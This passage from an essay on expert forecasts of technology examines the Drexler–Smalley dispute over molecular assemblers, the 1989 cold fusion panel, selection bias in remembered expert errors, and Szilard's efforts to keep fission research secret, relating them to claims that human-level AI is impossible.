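In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a technology that might have been as disruptive as human-level AI. His "assemblers" would be machines the size of large molecules that built products by putting reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. A factory of them could make almost anything cheaply, including copies of itself. Drexler also warned that badly designed assemblers might multiply out of control and consume the living world, a disaster that became known as "grey goo".

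The best-known person to call molecular assemblers impossible was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon and had helped to persuade Congress to fund nanotechnology. In Scientific American in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, he said, because the atom they were holding would often bond to them and could not be released. He concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world".

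Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Living cells already build proteins with a molecular machine, the ribosome, that doesn't hold every atom separately. In an exchange of letters published in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003, Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he said enzymes work in water and nothing that works in water could make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water, by mechanically guiding reactive molecules into place, but Smalley thought chemistry didn't work that way.

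The ribosome shows that some molecular machines can build things to a plan, just as the brain shows that matter can be intelligent, but it doesn't show that Drexler's much stiffer and drier machines would work. Smalley's finger argument was a good objection to a machine that Drexler hadn't designed, and later Smalley mostly asked for evidence that Drexler didn't have. Neither of them reported an experiment that could have settled the dispute.

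Smalley finished by accusing Drexler and his followers of having "scared our children". The complaint resembles the Stanford panel's impatience with frightening films, but money was also at stake. That same week, President Bush signed a law authorising billions of dollars for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme. Its leaders wanted the public to associate nanotechnology with better materials, electronics and cancer treatments, and grey goo was bad publicity. Russell's suspicion that researchers dismiss dangers to protect their field fits this case better than it fits the Stanford report.

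The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, was more careful than Smalley. Congress had asked it whether manufacturing at the molecular scale was technically feasible. Its 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*, said that people could calculate the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems in theory, but that what the systems would eventually achieve could not be "reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments that would connect the theoretical models to physical results. The US programme never made this a priority, and nobody has built an assembler in the forty years since Drexler's book.

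The programme's research on risks was mostly about very small particles. A substance that is harmless in lumps can be dangerous as a fine dust that gets deep into the lungs. In 2008, for example, researchers injected mice with long carbon nanotubes and saw inflammation and scarring similar to what asbestos causes. This work was useful because companies were already selling products that contained nanoparticles.

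Hardly any public money went to studying the risks of molecular manufacturing. These include grey goo, but Drexler came to think a more ordinary risk was more pressing. A country with very cheap and precise factories could build weapons faster than its rivals could respond. The Foresight Institute, a small non-profit that Drexler had co-founded, did the work that a large public programme had left aside. It published voluntary safety guidelines, such as not designing machines that could replicate in the wild.

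Of the episodes described here, this one comes closest to what Russell fears. Prominent scientists called a technology impossible, a large programme adopted their priorities, and "nanotechnology safety" came to mean toxicology. But this could have happened without Smalley. An official with $40 million to spend on safety would probably start with nanotubes, which were already in warehouses, rather than assemblers, which did not exist, even if she thought assemblers were quite possible by 2050. And if Smalley turns out to have been right, setting aside the risks from assemblers did no harm.

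### Cold fusion

Experts are sometimes right to rule out a technology, as they were with cold fusion. On 23 March 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had used a palladium electrode to pass an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The jar gave off more heat than they could explain by chemistry. If they were right, the world had a nearly limitless source of clean energy. Utah set aside $5 million for the research, and the university asked Congress for another $25 million.

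The US Department of Energy appointed a panel of about twenty scientists, led by the nuclear chemist John Huizenga and the physicist Norman Ramsey. The panel visited laboratories and compared results from many groups that had tried to repeat the experiment. It also had a strong argument from physics. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release a neutron about half the time. Producing one watt of heat this way would release nearly a trillion neutrons per second, enough to give a person a metre away a lethal dose within an hour. But Fleischmann and Pons were in good health, and nobody had detected anywhere near that many neutrons.

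In November 1989 the panel reported that the evidence for useful energy from cold fusion was unconvincing, and it advised against a special programme or new research centres. It didn't say cold fusion was impossible. It noted that one can always blame a failed experiment on the wrong conditions, and it was sympathetic to modest funding for well-designed experiments through the usual channels.

The panel's judgement has held up. A second review for the department in 2004 came to much the same conclusion. Between 2015 and 2019 Google paid about thirty researchers to try again, and they reported in *Nature* that they had found no sign of the effect. The panel saved at least part of the $25 million and probably much more, along with many scientists' time. It also meant that nobody had to work out how to regulate tabletop fusion reactors. Less research on a technology's risks is the right result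 when experts correctly rule the technology out.

The panel's reasoning resembles the reasoning that failed in the 1930s. The panel said that cold fusion would require an entirely new nuclear process, but fission was also an entirely new nuclear process when it was discovered in 1938. Fleischmann and Pons, however, claimed to have already produced the effect, so the panel could check whether the expected neutrons were there, and they weren't. Critics of atomic energy in 1933 could show that existing machines wasted energy, but they had no way to check what someone might discover five years later. Claims that human-level AI will never exist mostly can't be checked either, because they also depend on future discoveries.

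### Why famous mistakes can't give an error rate

People remember experts calling something impossible mainly when the experts turn out to be wrong, so a few stories like Rutherford's can't show that experts are usually wrong about this. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. That decision has been correct for 250 years and must have saved a lot of time, yet few people have heard of it. Experts' rejection of cold fusion is an exception, well known because the original claim was so sensational.

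Suppose experts ruled out 1,000 technologies and were wrong about 50 of them, and writers retell 40 of the mistakes but only 10 of the 950 correct judgements. A reader who collects all 50 of the retold stories will find that 80% are about mistakes, although the experts were wrong only 5% of the time. If the experts had been wrong about 300 of the technologies, and writers had again retold 40 mistakes and 10 correct judgements, the reader would have the same mix of stories. The reader therefore can't tell from the stories whether the experts were wrong 5% of the time or 30%.

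To estimate how often experts are wrong when they rule out a technology, someone would have to list such denials without looking at how they turned out, for example by taking every report in which a national academy assessed a technology between 1950 and 1980. They would also have to decide how to count cases that are still open, like Drexler's, and whether Rutherford was wrong if what he actually said was true. Even then, the rate for all technologies might be weak evidence about AI.

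A single case can show how something happens. One well-documented patient is enough to show that a drug can cause a rash, although it takes many to learn how often. Similarly, letters and memoirs can show whether people ignored a danger because they thought the technology was impossible.

Szilard's correspondence is unusually good evidence of whether belief affects precautions, because he made nearly the same request twice. When he asked British physicists for secrecy in 1935, they thought his chain reaction was unworkable and weren't interested. In the spring of 1939, after the discovery of fission, he and his friends proposed a similar scheme, and two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, who had split lithium, promptly agreed to support it. This fits the claim that people take precautions only once they believe a technology is possible, but other things had also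 changed. German troops had just marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and the request came from several respected physicists instead of one eccentric.

Others who knew about fission still refused to keep their research secret. When Szilard first raised secrecy with Fermi that January, Fermi said "Nuts!" He thought the conservative approach was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen. Fermi later agreed to delay publication, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris didn't. They had just shown that fission releases neutrons, so they had better evidence than almost anyone that a chain reaction might work. According to Weart, they disliked secrecy, worried about losing credit and funding to their rivals, and expected nuclear power stations long before bombs. They thought that a bomb was many years away, if anyone could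 build one at all, and they were right about the only kind they had imagined, a mass of many tons of natural uranium.
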